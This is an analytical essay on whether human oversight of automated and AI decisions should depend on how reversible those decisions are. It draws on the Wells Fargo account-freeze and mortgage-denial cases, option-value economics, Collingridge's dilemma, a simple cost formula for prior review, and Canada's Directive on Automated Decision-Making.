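# How oversight of AI should vary with how reversible its decisions are

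## What it means to undo a decision, and what oversight can consist of

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people check, correct or stop the decisions of automated systems. It takes time and money, and many reliable systems work in ways that even experts cannot fully follow, so rule-makers have to decide where to require it. One proposal is to base that choice on reversibility. Its supporters would let a system be opaque and act without asking if people can correct a wrong decision afterwards. Otherwise, a person would have to approve the decision first. The same rule might determine how much an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, may do alone.

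Two faults at the American bank Wells Fargo show why it matters whether a decision can be undone. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, found that the bank had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. The other fault was in a tool that helped decide which struggling borrowers could get easier mortgage terms. Fortune (2018) reported that the tool overestimated attorneys' fees from March 2010 to April 2018, and the bank turned down 870 homeowners who should have qualified. About 545 of them lost their homes to foreclosure.

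The account holders regained access to their money, while the borrowers got a settlement. Gibbs Mura, the law firm that co-led the borrowers' case, says on its page *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit* that a judge approved $18.5 million in 2020 for a class of more than 500 people, an average of less than $37,000 each before any legal fees. Should the same rules on explanation, approval and appeal have governed both programs, and if not, what should determine how the rules differ?

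### The parts of reversibility

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone with the power to undo a decision's effects can do so. The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, complained that writers on decision-making define the term poorly. He proposed treating it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Where a change falls on that scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroyed. Automated decisions raise two practical questions before these: whether anyone notices the error, and who can correct it.

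Some wrong decisions are harder to notice than others. A customer with a frozen account finds out at the first declined payment, but a borrower who is wrongly refused sees a refusal that looks like any correct one. This helps to explain how a wrong fee estimate could go uncorrected for eight years. Even a bank that notices an error may not act on it quickly. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo knew about the improper mortgage denials for years before it dealt with them.

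Power matters because whether a decision can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. The account holder could see the freeze but couldn't lift it, and the bank, which could, left it in place for two weeks. After a foreclosure sale, even the bank may be unable to help, because someone else now owns the house. Resources also matter, since a company with lawyers on retainer may be able to overturn a wrong decision that a tenant without savings would have to accept.

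The correction window is the time between a decision and the point after which nobody can undo its harm, and it can close abruptly. Under *§ 2924.12* of the California Civil Code, a borrower can ask a court to stop a foreclosure over a material breach of certain lending rules, as long as nobody has recorded the trustee's deed, which transfers the house to its buyer. Once the deed is recorded, the borrower can instead claim actual economic damages. Undoing a decision also costs more as time passes, which is why Verbruggen measures revocability by costs that depend on time. Early on, the bank only has to correct a number, but after the sale it would have to buy the house back from an owner who may not want to sell.

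Undoing a decision usually leaves some harm behind. A customer who regains an account after two weeks may have missed a rent payment, and the redress the CFPB ordered included compensation for frozen accounts. So the freeze was more reversible than the foreclosure, but not fully reversible.

How much harm remains is partly a value judgment. Verbruggen's test of substitutability depends on whether people care about the identical thing or about something that does the same job. A family that moves into an equally good house has lost something only if it cared about that particular home. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found that environmental scientists also use "reversible" and "irreversible" with normative as well as descriptive meaning. A bank that labels its own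 decisions "reversible" is therefore making a value judgment on its customers' behalf.

### Restoration, compensation and remedies on paper

Restoration means returning things to the state they would have been in without the decision. Compensation means making up for an irreversible loss, usually with money or a counter-action. Remediability is how far restoration and compensation together can repair the harm from a wrong decision.

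Lawyers have drawn the line between restoration and compensation in different places. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafted the rules on what states owe for unlawful acts, recorded two definitions of restitution, its term for restoration. The narrower definition requires the wrongdoer to re-establish the situation that existed before the act. The wider one requires the wrongdoer to establish the situation that would have existed if the act had never happened. The Commission chose the narrower definition because courts can apply it without working out what would have happened otherwise. It left losses suffered in the meantime to compensation.

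The wider definition is the better guide for automated decisions, because so much of the harm happens before the error is corrected. Unlocking an account restores the old balance but does nothing about the missed rent. However, the hypothetical inquiry that the wider definition requires is a burden. To say what restoration would mean for the 545 households, someone would have to estimate how each would have fared with easier mortgage terms, and some might have lost their homes anyway.

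The Commission also separated juridical restitution, such as annulling an unlawful measure, from material restitution, the return of people, territory or property. A housing office can cancel a wrongful eviction order, but if another family has moved in, the evicted family still has no home. Third parties often obstruct material restitution in this way. In a 1933 arbitration over forests in the Central Rhodope, the tribunal refused restitution because the claimant owned only a share in the business, the forests had changed since the taking, and other people had acquired rights in them. The Commission added that it matters whether such third parties acted in good faith and without notice of the claim.

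Under the rules that bind states, legal, practical or administrative difficulties do not make restitution impossible, although restitution is not required where its burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of choosing it over compensation. If the same rules applied to a bank or a ministry, it could not claim that a decision was irreversible merely because its software had no function for reopening a closed case.

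People also disagree about whether money can repair a harm. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for companies, defines irremediability as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Compensation counts only as far as it can do that. By this test, a payment might restore a borrower who wanted the value of the house and could buy another, but it would do much less for someone who had lived there for thirty years. People who agree on all the facts of the Wells Fargo settlement can still disagree about whether the foreclosures were remediable.

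Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists eleven criteria for the European Commission to weigh when it adds to the list of high-risk uses of AI. One is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, whatever technical means of correction exist. Another criterion is whether the law already provides effective redress, not counting claims for damages.

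### Forms of oversight

An institution can oversee a system in several ways, and can put more resources into one so that it can put fewer into another. These ways differ most in when they take place.

Explanations can help people before or after a harmful decision. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) points out that people can use a causal explanation before any decision exists. For example, an applicant who learns that weak references would sink an application can find better ones. After a decision, an explanation gives the person something to contest. A borrower who had seen the bank's fee estimate could have disputed it. Explanations can also mislead. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations.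 When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

Prior approval requires a person to agree before a decision or action takes effect. The review happens before the decision can do harm, but it delays every case, including those the system got right. At ten minutes a case, reviewing a million account freezes would take one person more than eighty working years, and a thief could empty an account while the freeze awaited review.

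In live monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs and can override it. The EDPS considers this the most consequential kind of human oversight, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Whether the operator can do so in time depends on override latency, the time needed to notice a fault and make an intervention work. In one example from the briefing, a system selects someone for arrest and search, and an officer then assesses the case and releases the suspect, too late to prevent the arrest.

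Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says such oversight works only if operators have a means of intervening, the information to judge the decision, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and it fell short on several of these conditions. Advisers could formally change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

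An appeal is a request, after a decision, that someone with authority review it and change it if it is wrong. Cases that nobody contests need no review. An appeal prevents harm only if the correction window is still open when the reviewer rules, so it matters a good deal whether the decision takes effect in the meantime. When a California court stops a foreclosure sale because of a lender's violation, the sale stays stopped until the court finds that the lender has remedied the violation. When a decision is suspended in this way, an appeal gives much the same protection as prior approval, but only to people who know to ask for it.

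Audit comes last, when investigators review a system's records to find out how it made decisions and whether they were lawful. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for keeping such records across the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to the consequences of its decisions, because problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions they built in. An audit cannot prevent harm that has already happened, but it can protect people whose cases have yet to be decided. A check of Wells Fargo's fee estimates in 2012 could have spared every family that the bank wrongly refused in the following six years.

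### Opacity and its causes

Opacity is the degree to which the people affected by a decision, or responsible for it, cannot find out why a system made it. Like reversibility, it comes in degrees and depends on the person. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are in no position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. For example, the engineer who built a credit model may understand why it refused an application when the applicant does not.

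The standard classification of why AI systems are opaque, by the researcher Jenna Burrell, lists three causes. The first is secrecy, where a company hides its data or methods to protect its business. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, where the information is available but only a specialist could read it. The third is the complexity of the model itself, whose mathematics does not match the way people reason, so even specialists struggle to understand it. Several causes can operate at once, so a model may remain incomprehensible even after the company discloses how it works.

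Cobbe and colleagues add a more mundane cause of opacity to Burrell's three. They call it unwitting opacity, and it occurs when the people who build and run a system never think to record what an investigator would later need. They also adopt two kinds of opacity from research on transparency, in which an organisation obscures the relevant facts with too much or badly presented information, deliberately in one kind and accidentally in the other.

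The cause of the opacity matters because some causes are much easier to remove than others. A regulator can order a company to open its files, and an organisation can start keeping records, without making any model less accurate. Complexity is harder to remove and may require a different model. So the case for tolerating opacity in reversible decisions is strongest when the cause is complexity, which was not the problem with the overestimated attorney's fee. The case is weak for secrecy, which an institution could often end with little harm to the quality of its decisions.

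Opacity can also make a decision harder to reverse. People who cannot learn why a system refused them are less likely to suspect a mistake and less able to prove one, so errors last longer and may become impossible to correct before anyone complains. A rule that permits opacity because a decision is reversible has to account for this effect.

### Severity and accuracy

Severity is how bad a wrong decision is and how many people it harms. Accuracy is how often the system decides correctly. Neither determines how reversible a decision is. Wrongly freezing a family's only account the day before rent is due is a severe error, but a bank can lift the freeze in minutes. If a photo program permanently deletes one blurred picture, the loss is trivial but can't be undone. A music service can misjudge most of a listener's tastes, and the listener only has to skip a few songs. A program that approves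 houses for auction may err only once in ten thousand cases, but that error still takes somebody's home.

Official definitions sometimes combine these properties. The UN guide for companies treats severity as a combination of the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected and irremediability. Under the EU's rule about health, safety and fundamental rights, whether an outcome can count as easily reversible depends on the kind of harm. Combining the properties may be sensible policy, but it obscures the disagreement over which should matter most.

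There are four main views. Some hold that reversibility should determine how much oversight there is and when it happens, and that a simple cost formula can express this balance. Most lawmakers put severity first and treat reversibility as one consideration among several. Others, whose main examples come from medicine, hold that an opaque system can be acceptable if it has proven accurate. And some hold that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that shape their lives, even when those decisions are accurate and easy to undo.

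## The view that reversibility should set the oversight

The case for putting reversibility first predates the debate about AI oversight. In the 1970s economists worked out why it can be worth paying to keep a choice open. A few years later David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people who cannot foresee the effects of their decisions should prefer decisions they can correct. Recent writers on AI have adopted both arguments, sometimes without their original conditions.

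### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how planners should treat a development that would permanently change the environment. Their example was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but they cannot undo the logging. If they do not yet know what the forest is worth, logging it also gives up the chance to act on what they would have learned. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should subtract this loss from the expected benefits of an irreversible decision. Economists call the amount subtracted the quasi-option value.

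Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.4 probability of losing 100. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average. If the institution instead waits until it knows which outcome would occur, it loses 10 by waiting but can avoid acting if the outcome would be bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 on average. An institution that checks only whether acting has a positive expected value would act now and give up 30 in expected value.

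Now suppose that the institution can undo the action, at a loss of 5, before any harm accrues. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58, which is better than waiting. The odds and the stakes haven't changed, but the institution gets the benefit without delay and takes the loss of 5 only when things go wrong. Acting now is worth less if reversal is slow. If 20 of harm accrues before the institution undoes the action, it loses 25 in each bad outcome, and acting now is worth 60 − 0.4 × 25 = 50, the same as waiting. With any more harm than that, the institution should wait.

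*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for investors, which is to make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the information gained is worth. In the example where the decision can't be undone, the information is worth 40 because it lets the institution avoid a 40% chance of losing 100. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 40.

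*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes three conditions that Fisher later listed for an option value of this kind: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. The second condition is easy to forget in discussions of human oversight. Holding a decision for a day achieves nothing if nobody reviews it, or if the reviewer has no information that the system lacked.

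Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices with linear benefits. Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how large a credit limit to grant or how widely to deploy a system. Some economists have modeled such choices and found that the prospect of learning can lead people to commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the usual definition of flexibility is too narrow, and that the true exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. Fisher was defending his own result, but the reply narrows the dispute to fairly unusual conditions.

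Two recent papers apply the idea to AI. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that systems built to maximise expected value will undervalue the ability to act differently later, because they treat a decision as a single calculation. The example above supports a narrower claim, that a system makes this mistake when it leaves waiting off its list of options. The figure of 50 for waiting is itself an expected value, so a system that compares acting now with waiting gets the right answer.

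The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), which sets out how an AI model should behave, goes further. Where consequences might be irreversible, the model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance. This is risk aversion, which Narain and colleagues distinguish from the value of flexibility, and it needs its own justification. The specification's justification is that people can learn from a recoverable error but not from a catastrophe. This is a good reason for caution about disasters that would leave nobody able to put things right. It has less force for a lender that makes thousands of modest decisions a week, since its gains and losses largely average out.

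### Choosing what people can correct

Calculating option value requires probabilities, but Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is meant for cases where nobody has them. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people could easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air or on city life.

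Collingridge saw no hope of escaping this dilemma through better prediction, so he looked for ways to make later correction easier. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can eliminate that damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". Where people cannot know that cost in advance, he advised them to choose options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they are wrong.

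He also claimed that people can judge how flexible a system is without knowing how it will interact with the world. This is a large part of the view's appeal for AI oversight. A bank that installs a fraud filter can find out beforehand whether its staff are able to lift a freeze within the hour, even though it cannot know how often the filter will flag honest customers.

The claim is only partly right, because correcting an error also depends on someone noticing it, and whether anyone does depends on the outside world. Still, *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) builds on much the same idea. It argues that nobody can realistically design an open-ended AI system to be correct in every case, so designers should ask which of its actions are materially irreversible and which human institutions can still interrupt it.

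Ghanem (2026) states this view most explicitly in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about AI systems that write, protect and attack software. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of five criteria for deciding how much a system may do alone, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". The other four are the severity of the harm, the time available, whether there is an independent check, and how far an attacker could influence the system's inputs.

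Ghanem ranks reversibility first but also applies other tests. An AI should have full autonomy only if its action is easy to undo, has minor consequences, can be checked independently and is hard for an attacker to influence. When a decision must be made too quickly for a person to review it, a good independent check can replace reversibility. When there is time to ask, an action with severe consequences can need a person's approval even if it could be undone.

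Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that the ability to correct mistakes costs money. An organisation has to monitor the system, keep spare capacity and employ people who can put errors right. Its budget is limited, so to decide how much to spend on this, it needs some idea of how often the system will go wrong and how badly. Collingridge says nobody has this information. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted. Croy is right that reversibility alone cannot determine how much to spend.

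### When prior review pays

A simple formula shows what else an institution has to know. Suppose that a system decides wrongly in a fraction p of cases, and that each wrong decision causes a loss L if nobody corrects it. Later correction removes a fraction r of that loss, the recovered share, after allowing for what the correction itself costs. The expected harm that remains is p × L × (1 − r) per decision. If a person who reviews each case beforehand catches a fraction d of the errors, and each review costs c in staff time and delay, then prior review pays when

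p × L × (1 − r) × d > c.

The earlier example is a special case of this formula, with p = 0.4, L = 100, a waiting cost of 10, and d = 1 because waiting revealed every error. The formula gives a threshold of r = 75%. This matches the example, where acting and waiting tied when the institution still bore 25 of a possible loss of 100 (20 in harm and 5 for undoing the decision).

In an example closer to office work, a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and each error loses $10,000. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs $15. If nobody could correct errors afterwards, each review would prevent $120 of harm on average. Reviewing every case is therefore worthwhile as long as later correction would recover less than 87.5% of the loss. If the loss, L, is ten times larger, the threshold rises to 98.75%. The table adds a system that makes a tenth as many errors, with the same reviewer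 and cost per review.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Prior review pays if later correction recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | less than 87.5% |
| 2% | $100,000 | less than 98.75% |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | never pays |
| 0.2% | $100,000 | less than 87.5% |

Two decisions can be equally reversible and still need different oversight. If correction recovers 90% of the loss in both, the system with a 2% error rate needs no prior review at $10,000 per error but does at $100,000. The more accurate system does not need review at $10,000 per error even if nobody can ever undo its mistakes, because each review would prevent only $12 of harm. Reversibility scales the harm from the stakes and the error rate, so it can't determine the oversight by itself. Sunstein similarly describes irreversibility as an amplifier of harm.

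The formula does support looking at reversibility early. Suppose the bank has no good estimate of p. At $10,000 per error, if correction recovers 99% of the loss, review saves money only if the system is wrong in more than a quarter of cases. If correction recovers nothing, that threshold falls to one case in 400. So an institution can run a highly reversible process with only a rough idea of its accuracy, but it needs precise evidence to run an irreversible one. This version of Collingridge's argument holds despite Croy's objection, and it is probably the best reason to tolerate a system that nobody fully understands.

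The other quantities in the formula are less certain than they appear. A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may adopt its mistakes, so d can be lower than a test suggests. Ghanem proposes measuring this effect by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the system's own errors by the rate at which the reviewer misses independently planted ones. If a reviewer misses 40% of the planted errors and the ratio is 1.5, the reviewer misses 60% of the real ones. In the first row of the table, the threshold would then fall from 87.5% to 81.25%. Review also adds less if the errors it catches are obvious ones that customers would have reported anyway.

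The bank pays c, but the borrower bears most of L, so a bank that counts only its own expected losses, such as legal settlements, will review too few cases. Some people will also object to putting a dollar figure on the loss at all. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, drawn from environmental ethics, in which a loss is irreversible because the thing lost is unique and money does not measure its value. Someone who feels this way about a home of thirty years will not accept that a large enough r removes the need for review if r is mostly compensation.

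### When a remedy can replace an explanation

The same reasoning applies to opacity. An explanation can let an applicant prevent an error before the decision, and a remedy repairs the harm afterwards. If explanations prevent a fraction e of the errors, the remaining expected harm is p × L × (1 − e) × (1 − r), so each measure is worth less when the other works well. If correction already recovers 95% of the loss, even a perfect explanation could prevent only the remaining 5%. A card company could reasonably use an opaque filter to hold suspicious payments if customers can release them at once from their phones.

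An explanation can also substitute for a remedy when nobody can repair the harm, provided it arrives while the applicant can still change something. It is of little use to an applicant whom the model has misjudged despite an accurate file, unless someone has the authority to act on the objection.

All this assumes that r stays the same when the institution withholds the explanation, but withholding it also makes errors harder to recognise. Suppose that only 40% of wrongly refused applicants recognise the error, and that correction removes 95% of the harm for those who do. The recovered share is then 38%. If giving reasons raises the proportion who recognise the error to 80%, the recovered share doubles to 76%.

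A remedy can therefore replace an explanation when the people harmed can recognise and prove the error without being told the reasons, and when the correction comes in time. The Wells Fargo account freezes met the first condition, but the mortgage refusals did not. How often such corrections succeed depends on how well appeals work. Replacing explanations with remedies also assumes that explanations matter only because they prevent or repair harm. People who think institutions owe reasons for their decisions would reject that assumption.

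### Delay and refusal can also be irreversible

The view becomes harder to apply when inaction does lasting harm. Sunstein points out that because time runs in one direction, every loss is in some sense irreversible. If a project starts five years late, what it would have produced in those years is lost. He adds that serious and lasting harms often lie on both sides of a choice. For example, cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. In such cases, a rule that forbids every risk of irreversible harm would forbid all the options. Sunstein says in *Paralyzing Principle* that precaution in general forbids every imaginable step, "including no step at all".

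Climate economists have used option value to reach opposite conclusions, because both emissions and investments can be irreversible. Some argue for cutting emissions early, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Others argue for waiting, because a country that builds expensive equipment cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. Sunstein thinks that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the investment, but he reaches that conclusion by weighing the losses on each side, since irreversibility alone doesn't show which losses matter more.

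The specification in *SIGMA* deals with the problem by assuming that people can usually return to a missed opportunity. In the two-period example, waiting was worth 50 because the institution could still act after learning the truth. If the opportunity survives the wait only half the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20, no more than acting at once with no way to undo it. If the opportunity is more likely than not to disappear, the institution should act now. A patient whose treatment window is closing, or a family that needs emergency housing tonight, may be in this position.

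The Wells Fargo mortgage case suggests a practical danger in requiring a person's agreement only for actions that change something. In the bank's software, an approval changed the terms of a loan and a refusal changed nothing. Such a rule would have let all 870 wrongful refusals through, although refusal was the decision that could lead to a family losing its home.

Supporters can answer that an organization should assess refusal and delay like any other decision, and require review wherever the loss is harder to undo. That seems right. A benefits office might then let a system approve emergency payments on its own but require a person to confirm each refusal. But if the office can't easily recover money paid by mistake, wrong approvals and wrong refusals are both hard to reverse, and the office has to compare how frequent and how serious they are.

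Sometimes an institution can redesign an urgent action to make it reversible. Ghanem would let a security system block a suspicious source of internet traffic without asking anyone, as long as the block expires automatically. People can authorise a class of such reversible actions in advance and check a sample afterwards, so urgency does not force them to accept permanent measures. Under Ghanem's rule, the system may not take an urgent action outside that class without approval, even if there is no time to get it. If only a permanent action would be effective in an emergency and approval cannot come in time, the institution has to accept the damage.

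### Dependence on a system

An institution may be able to reverse every decision an AI system makes and still be unable to stop using the system. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Croy explains that a technology becomes entrenched because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on Collingridge's dilemma, describes how a technology can become embedded in bureaucratic routines as well as capital equipment.

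Suppose a benefits office adopts a scoring system. In the first year, its caseworkers can overturn any score, and the office could go back to the old procedure within a week. Five years later, the experienced caseworkers have left, other departments have built their databases around the scores, and new staff have never assessed a case unaided. The office can still overturn any individual score, but it can no longer do without the system, even though nobody decided to depend on it.

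The formula for prior review does not account for this harm, because it counts only the harm from single decisions. An office could apply the formula, find each time that errors were easy to correct, and extend the system step by step until the office had no alternative to it. Entrenchment also makes the individual decisions less reversible, since a reviewer who has never assessed a case unaided is less likely to recognise a wrong score. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the system and that people always decide whether to retrain or replace a model.

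Private incentives may make the dependence worse. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose how much to rely on AI assistance. Moderate use can benefit everyone, because some of the effort it saves was redundant. Heavier use wears down people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, and past a threshold that capacity can no longer stay high. Users take only part of this loss into account, so they adopt more AI than is best for everyone. This result assumes that assistance replaces human effort in exploring problems, and it may not hold where assistance prompts people to explore more.

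How fast to adopt a system depends on how people learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. In that case, people learn little by waiting, and faster adoption is generally better, especially if society can reverse it. But this argument is weakest for systems that become deeply entrenched, because the use that reveals their harms also makes them harder to remove. In a commentary for a general audience, Gans (2024) calls for small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and for reforms that would make adoption easier to reverse.

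In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that can expand a technology but never shrink it. Both expanding and waiting yield information, but expanding risks locking in something dangerous and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that knows something worrying can always expand more slowly than the cap allows, and when it does so to keep its own options open, society also benefits.

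A benefits office could follow the same logic by limiting the share of cases the system decides and leaving the rest to caseworkers. The caseworkers would keep their skills, and the office could compare their decisions with the system's. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge similarly advised keeping several technical options available, preferring small units to large ones, and continuing to monitor a technology after it has become entrenched.

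Maintaining the old procedure costs money every year, so Croy's question of how much to pay arises again. Suppose abandoning the system would cost $5 million if the office had kept the old procedure and $50 million if it had not. If there is a one in ten chance that the office will have to abandon the system, keeping the procedure is worth up to $4.5 million.

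## The view that severity comes first, as most laws have it

Most lawmakers set the level of oversight by how likely a system is to do harm and how severe that harm would be. They treat reversibility as one factor among several, as does Singapore's framework for AI agents. A draft risk methodology from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, grades risk by the scale, scope and likelihood of potential harms. Canada and the European Union have the most detailed rules of this kind, and both had to decide how to treat reversibility.

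### Reasons to start with severity

Some harms are grave even when brief. The mistaken arrest in the EDPS's example is soon over, but the police have still detained and searched an innocent person. A hospital system might wrongly withhold pain relief for one night until a nurse corrects the mistake, with no lasting injury to the patient. A rule based only on how quickly staff could change a decision might let both systems act alone.

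Supporters of reversibility can reply that the harm is irreversible even though the prescription is easy to change, because nobody can give the patient that night back. That is true, but almost every wrong decision causes some irreversible harm, so someone still has to ask how bad that harm is. If correction recovers 95% of a $1 million loss, the remaining $50,000 is five times as much as a $10,000 loss that nobody can recover.

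Under the earlier formula for prior review, low severity can rule out review just as high reversibility can. For the reviewer in that example, an unrecoverable $100 error is equivalent to a $10,000 error that is 99% recoverable, and neither justifies review unless the system is wrong very often. An institution can therefore screen its decisions by either property, and it makes sense to start with whichever it can judge more reliably before the system goes into use.

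Severity is usually easier to judge in advance than reversibility. Officials know roughly what is at stake in an asylum claim or a disability benefit when they decide to automate it, whichever software they buy. Whether a wrong refusal can be reversed depends on whether applicants notice it, whether they can get help and how long they must wait for an appeal. If the appeals office loses half its staff, every refusal becomes harder to reverse, even if the system stays the same. A legislator who writes one rule for thousands of systems can't keep track of these conditions for each one.

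Grading AI oversight by severity also extends a principle that courts and officials already use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets the rules for automated decisions in Canada's federal government, states in its definition of procedural fairness that the law requires more of it when a decision is more significant and affects people's rights and interests more.

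Still, severity can be hard to judge. Two weeks without a bank account is an inconvenience for someone with a second account and a crisis for someone without one. The likelihood of harm can be even harder to estimate, because an institution may not learn a system's error rate until the system has run for some time. According to the guidance for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that departments use to grade their systems, risks are hard to anticipate fully during development. Under that guidance, departments should review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

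### Canada's four levels

The directive took effect in 2019. It covers software that makes administrative decisions about people or businesses, or helps an official make them, for example by scoring or summarising an application. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces.

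Before a department uses a system, it completes the questionnaire, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The 2023 text of the directive described each level by the size of the impact and how long the effects would often last. The level determined what the department had to do.

| Level | Impact | Effects are often | Final decision | Explanation | Peer review | Approval to operate |
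|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | System may decide | General, published | None | None required |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | System may decide | Individual, for refusals and regulatory actions | At least one expert | None required |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Person must decide | As for level II | At least one expert | Deputy head |
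| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Person must decide | As for level II | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

The most important change comes between levels II and III, where a person has to take over the final decision. The 2023 text said that high-impact decisions "often" have effects that are difficult to reverse, but it did not make reversibility a separate test. This leaves it unclear which level applies when severity and reversibility point to different ones. If a system wrongly cancels a traveller's passport the day before her mother's funeral, the passport office can issue a new one within a week. The impact on the traveller is high, which suggests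 level III, but the cancellation is reversible and short-lived, which suggests level II. Whether a person has to approve such cancellations depends on whether the department goes by impact or by reversibility.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed describing each level by the context in which the system operates, the impact of its decisions and the data it uses. Reversibility would no longer have its own sentence. Level III would instead cover decisions likely to have "high, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing impacts" on interests such as rights, health or income. The proposal kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at levels III and IV. For the two lower levels, it added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system.

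Other parts of the proposal would probably do more to make wrong decisions reversible. Departments would have to ensure that ways of challenging a decision are "timely, effective, and easy to access". They would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use those records to correct problems. Both duties would apply at every level. The 2023 text only required departments to provide whatever recourse was available.

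The Secretariat updated the directive in the summer of 2025, according to the *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reported that departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into compliance. The section numbers in the Secretariat's guidance of May 2026 differ from those in the proposal, so the Secretariat evidently made further changes before adopting the text. The guidance still follows the proposal's general approach. It first lists the interests at stake (rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems), then adds that impact levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, context and data. Under the guidance, human involvement still rises with the impact level.

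This is a change of emphasis from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which gave departments reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguished the impact levels. Canada's written guidance thus once came close to putting reversibility first, but the tool's scoring never did.

### What the Canadian score measures

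As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them concern the impact of the decision and are worth up to 52 points. The 16 questions about data are worth slightly more, up to 55. The other questions cover the project (up to 22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). A system that scores up to 25% of the total is in level I. Level II runs to 50%, level III to 75% and level IV to 100%.

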